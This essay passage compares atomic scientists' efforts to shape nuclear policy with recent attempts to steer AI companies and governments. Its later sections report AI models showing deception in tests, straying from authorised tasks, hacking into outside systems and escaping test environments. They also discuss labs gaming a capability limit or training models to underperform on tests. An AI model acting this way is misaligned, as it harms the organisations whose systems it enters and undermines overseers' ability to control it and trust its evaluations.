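Historians also disagree about whether anyone could still have changed the plan. According to Burr's summary, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made a real choice among several forms of diplomacy and warfare, while Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein doubts that Truman understood what he was approving. According to a review by the historian Eric Ross, Wellerstein thinks that Truman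 mostly let the project run and that he believed Hiroshima was a military base.

Truman made one change before the attack, when Stimson persuaded him to remove the historic city of Kyoto from the list of targets. Unlike Szilard, Stimson saw the president regularly and asked for something that required little sacrifice from the military. But Wellerstein argues that Stimson helped mislead Truman about Hiroshima by exaggerating how much it differed from Kyoto. Nagasaki took Kyoto's place on the list.

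Szilard addressed his petition to Truman, but if Bernstein and Wellerstein are right, Truman hardly thought he had a decision to make. The day after the Nagasaki bombing, he ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his approval, citing the horror of killing so many people. The bombings seem to have affected him more than any advice he received beforehand.

### The campaign for civilian control

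The scientists could make part of their case in public once the war ended. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy and imposed long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it, but hundreds of younger scientists did not, and some went to Washington to brief journalists and members of Congress. They formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. Members of Franck's group helped to found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

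Their campaign stalled the bill and helped Senator Brien McMahon promote a civilian alternative, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. A commission of five civilians then took charge of making the bombs.

This was the scientists' clearest success, though they may have been pushing Truman in a direction he already favoured. Horgan, in *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will*, describes Wellerstein's view that the civilian deaths in Japan shocked Truman into resisting his generals' demands for control. But Truman had at first seemed to support the War Department's bill, which might have passed quickly if nobody had objected. The scientists gained time for an alternative and helped build support for it in Congress.

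The scientists won less than many of them wanted. The Act kept strict secrecy, with the death penalty for the worst offences, and gave the military a formal advisory role. The civilian commission went on to build thousands of bombs, and in 1951 Truman transferred a few bombs to military custody.

### The Baruch Plan

The scientists also had a detailed plan for international control. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, March 1946) set it out for a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state. The report is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Acheson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board that wrote it. The board thought inspectors could not reliably police national plants that were only a short step from making bombs, so it proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous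 plants itself. If a country seized a plant, the others would know at once.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

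A more tactful negotiator than Baruch would probably have failed too, though Ross counts Baruch's appointment among Truman's missteps. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the plan would have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet plants. The scientists had persuaded their own government to make an extraordinary offer, but they had no influence over Stalin. In 1947 Szilard published an open letter, *To Stalin*, because he could not get permission to send one privately.

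### The test ban

Radioactive fallout gave the public a more personal reason to care about the bomb. In 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists in St Louis later measured radioactive strontium in baby teeth. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

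Other scientists worked inside governments. President Eisenhower's science advisers told him in 1958 that a test ban would benefit the United States, and Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva that summer to design a monitoring system. But the physicists Teller and Lawrence had argued for more tests in 1957, telling Eisenhower that testing could produce "clean" bombs with little fallout.

Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled over how many inspections were needed to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the air, under water and in space, where they could detect them from outside each other's territory. Fallout dropped sharply, but underground testing continued, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

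The historian Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit for the treaty to the worldwide protest movement, while the political scientist Matthew Evangelista emphasises contacts between Western and Soviet scientists. Other accounts stress the fright caused by the missile crisis and both leaders' wish to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. Public pressure seems to have mattered, because the treaty ended the fallout that people feared but did little to limit the arms race.

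### Why some attempts succeeded

| Attempt | Channel | Timing | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter | Private, through an adviser | 1939, before a US bomb programme | Support uranium research and secure ore | A committee and $6,000; a large programme two years later |
| Bohr's mission | Private meetings | 1944, about a year before the first test | Approach Stalin about joint control | Rejection and suspicion |
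| Franck Report | Official memorandum | June 1945, after advisers had recommended an attack | Demonstrate the bomb or keep it hidden | No visible effect |
| Szilard's petition | Official channels | July 1945, days before the order to bomb | Publish surrender terms first | Truman never saw it |
| Atomic Energy Act | Public campaign | 1945–46, while Congress was deciding | Civilian control | A civilian commission, with strict secrecy |
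| International control | Government panel, then the UN | 1946, after the war | International ownership of dangerous plants | Failure to win Soviet agreement |
| Test ban | Public campaign, advisers and expert talks | 1954–63 | An end to testing | A partial ban |

Each time the scientists succeeded, they asked for something the leader already wanted or could easily accept. Roosevelt feared a German bomb, Truman disliked military control, and Kennedy wanted a test ban. None of the seven attempts clearly made a leader abandon an aim he held firmly. But a leader who shares an aim may still need a workable plan or votes in Congress, and scientists helped to supply both.

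Public campaigns did better than private appeals, but the comparison is unfair to the private appeals because the scientists made their hardest requests in 1944 and 1945, when secrecy ruled out a public campaign. Publicity helped most where an institution could act on it, as Congress could by overruling the War Department. It too failed to secure international control, which the United Nations had no power to impose on Stalin. The test ban needed no strong international body because each side could detect violations itself.

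The scientists' bargaining power also declined as the work progressed. Nobody could have built a bomb without physicists in 1939, but by July 1945 the army had almost everything it needed from them. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, and he is the only scientist known to have quit the project on grounds of conscience. If dozens of his colleagues had left with him, they might have delayed the bomb. The petition's signers in Chicago could no longer have delayed it by quitting, because their part of the work was largely finished.

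## What attempts to steer AI companies and governments have achieved

By July 1945 the army no longer needed most of the physicists who had made the bomb possible. Some AI researchers tried to avoid that position by founding the laboratories themselves. Others have argued with their managers, signed agreements with a president or campaigned for votes. Judging any of these attempts requires comparing what changed with what would probably have happened anyway, which always involves some guesswork.

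### Founding a company to steer AI

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then one of the leading AI laboratories, a year earlier. OpenAI started that December as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges and a promise to benefit humanity as a whole. Altman started from the same premise as the influence claim, that someone will hold the power whatever everyone else does, and concluded that he and his friends should hold some of it.

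The founders soon came to fear one another as well. When they discussed turning OpenAI into a business in 2017, Musk wanted control of it. Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk's terms would let him become the dictator. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI still needed far more money than donors were giving, so in 2019 it created a for-profit arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft.

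Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how to make them safe, and that only an organisation that can afford to build such models has that access. Amodei also hoped for a "race to the top", in which other companies would copy a careful competitor's practices.

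Other companies did copy Anthropic to some extent. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar one three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written similar policies without Anthropic's example.

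### Whether the founders sped up the race

OpenAI helped prevent the outcome Altman feared in 2015, since Google now has several close rivals. But it probably also sped up the AI race. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and merged the company's two main AI laboratories. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

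Anthropic had tried to avoid setting off such a race. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, partly because releasing it might have sped up progress elsewhere. ChatGPT came out about half a year later, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. One company's restraint delayed the public race by a few months at most. By 2023 Anthropic was telling potential investors, in a document that TechCrunch obtained, that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. It was raising money on the prospect of the kind of lead that worries people who fear concentrated power. So far no company has gained such a lead. The leading companies remain close together, and open-weight models follow within months.

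The founders can reply that other companies would have raced to build AI anyway. Google's researchers had published the basic design of today's language models in 2017, and by early 2022 the company had built very large models that it had not released. Meta and several Chinese companies had the money to compete. Nobody knows how much later these companies would have started competing seriously, and the case for founding a careful company depends on how much it speeds up the others.

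Suppose that a careless developer has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 10 percent chance. If only careless developers exist, the risk is 20 percent. A careful company with one chance in three of getting there first would reduce it to about 17 percent. But if the extra competition raises every developer's risk by a proportion r, entering the race helps only if

(1 + r) × (⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 20%) < 20%

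This holds when r is below 20 percent. The numbers are invented, and the formula omits safety research that other companies can use. But it shows that founders and critics can agree Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and still disagree about whether it should exist.

The founders' incentives have also changed since they made that judgement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

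### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026 OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cites the Wall Street Journal's account that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said the next day, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

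This is close to the best that influence from inside can achieve, because the executives gave up a planned launch in response to evidence from their own staff. The sacrifice was modest, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

According to Basu, The New York Times reported on 29 September, while Altman was giving a keynote speech, that OpenAI executives had dismissed earlier internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The danger became public between those warnings and the shelved launch. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents during testing (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By then, a model that strayed from its authorised tasks was an obvious legal and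 commercial risk. Newspapers also normally ask for comment before they publish, so OpenAI's managers may have known that the Times report was coming when they shelved the model, though this is conjecture.

The managers might therefore have stopped this launch even without pressure from their staff. But they could hardly have known about the deception if nobody had tested for it. The staff's main contribution may have been information. Test results are harder to dismiss than a warning without evidence because an executive can check them.

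Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that by November many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found those models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

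Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from criminal misuse of the models, but it would give a few executives exclusive access to the most capable AI, which is one of the three risk factors for a coup that Davidson and colleagues identify. Anthropic objected that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The hacking incidents support this objection, because the models involved had got out of test environments.

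### The White House accord

Companies and outside groups were meanwhile trying to influence the government. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order setting up voluntary government review of frontier models before release (PPC Land). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the new order, according to Fortune (2026). The administration kept the details of the review confidential, and in September a group of organisations asked Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

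On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six company leaders: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for NVIDIA. The accord applies to the models companies are building now, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter).

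The text takes up about a page. Mascellino describes four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
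3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The signatories added that governments might eventually have good reason to make these steps legally binding.

The accord contains no legal sanctions. Trump called it "morally binding", said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to appoint someone to oversee it. The accord named no auditors (Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026)), but the SI Force's deadline for hiring them is 31 December.

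Much of this would probably have happened anyway. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among seven companies that promised Biden that independent experts would help test their models before release, and NVIDIA made the same promise that September. OpenAI already had a safety committee of directors, and European law already required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The accord mainly extended outside checks beyond models to companies' controls and added the signature of Musk, whose company xAI had not joined the 2023 promise.

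### Rival readings of the accord

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The accord's text fits both views, because it mentions future laws without committing anyone to pass them.

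The administration's other statements that day were closer to Sacks's view. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Amodei, the best-known advocate of slower development, had signed a document that required nobody to slow down. He did not get what he most wanted, and he may also have lent the president some respectability, as the doubters did in Johnson's White House.

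Critics focused on who would check the companies. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still decide how much oversight they get and what it covers. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) calls for binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race could reduce the danger.

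An auditor of technology companies raised a more practical problem in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). If nobody sets rules for audits, thorough auditors risk losing business to superficial ones. Suppose a thorough audit costs $5 million and finds faults that delay a launch, while a superficial one costs $1 million and finds nothing. Under the accord, a company could choose the superficial audit and truthfully report that it had kept its promise.

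The accord's supporters have a reasonable case too. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Technical standards are hard to write into law while the technology changes every few months, and companies that have already hired auditors may be less resistant to a law requiring them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading companies a positive step in many ways, though it left some questions unanswered.

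Voluntary commitments can lead to laws or replace them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that treating such commitments as permanent could produce a decade of them without any enforceable rules. The atomic scientists who founded the federation faced a similar choice in 1945, and lobbied Congress for a law instead of relying on the War Department's good intentions.

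### Offers of restraint from company leaders

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman went further than the accord and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Constantin reports that the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

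Such limits need a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicts better has a lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and models have generally become more capable as their perplexity has fallen.

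Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

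A company could game the measure simply by dividing the text into tokens differently. If a model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 4,096, its perplexity is 8 when the passage is split into four tokens and 4 when it is split into six. An agreement could solve that problem by requiring a per-character measure, but it would be much harder to stop a company from training its model to do badly on the test.

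Kaplan's objections are good, and his reply offered more than politeness, since a rival published data and offered to help. But by 5 December the companies had not agreed on any limit. Both companies also had other reasons to make such offers, because their staff were worried and a new Congress was about to take up regulation. An agreed limit would bind the leaders first and give slower rivals time to catch up, which would reduce the danger of one company pulling far ahead. It would also let the leading companies decide among themselves how capable everyone's AI may become.

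### The lawsuit against a slowdown

American antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

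The suit looks weak if it rests only on public statements. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors does not establish an agreement, since each may have its own reasons. A signed limit on capability would be easier to challenge, because it would be an agreement, and competitors who agree to delay a better product normally harm their customers. Encouragement from officials might not protect the companies that signed. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for fixing prices, despite their argument that the government had known about and encouraged the scheme.

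Antitrust law, which is meant to prevent concentrated economic power, also makes it harder for powerful companies to restrain themselves together. A general exemption would be worse, because companies allowed to agree on how quickly AI improves could also use their meetings to divide up customers or keep out newcomers. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting the limits itself, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

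### Pressure through voters

The September meeting in the White House produced a more concrete offer for people who live near planned data centres than for safety advocates. Residents' protests had spread across the country and drawn support from both parties. Trump said that the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or act to reduce energy costs, and suggested that continued opposition might force data centres to move elsewhere (Rugaber and colleagues). The residents had no special access to the president, but they had leverage because a data centre needs land, power and usually a permit. That leverage was limited to those needs, and schools and electricity bills have little to do with who controls the AI.

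In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to prompt hearings and subpoenas. Unlike the accord, a subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents, such as the internal warnings that OpenAI's executives dismissed.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democrats would probably have won both houses without it. But the analysis also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring safety rules did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Politicians who see that industry money did not save its candidates may worry less about offending the companies,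 even if the money had little effect on the results.

People and companies in the AI industry also fund political campaigns over how to regulate it. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI and started with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety rules. Both donors were trying to influence the voters who are supposed to restrain AI companies. Voters could still reject either campaign, whereas they had no part in writing the accord.

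The elections have not yet produced a law, and Trump can veto what the new Congress passes. Team Human, the campaign Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, demands an international agreement to slow AI down, which even a good American law would not achieve. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but Trump made clear that he did not want to cooperate much further "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"
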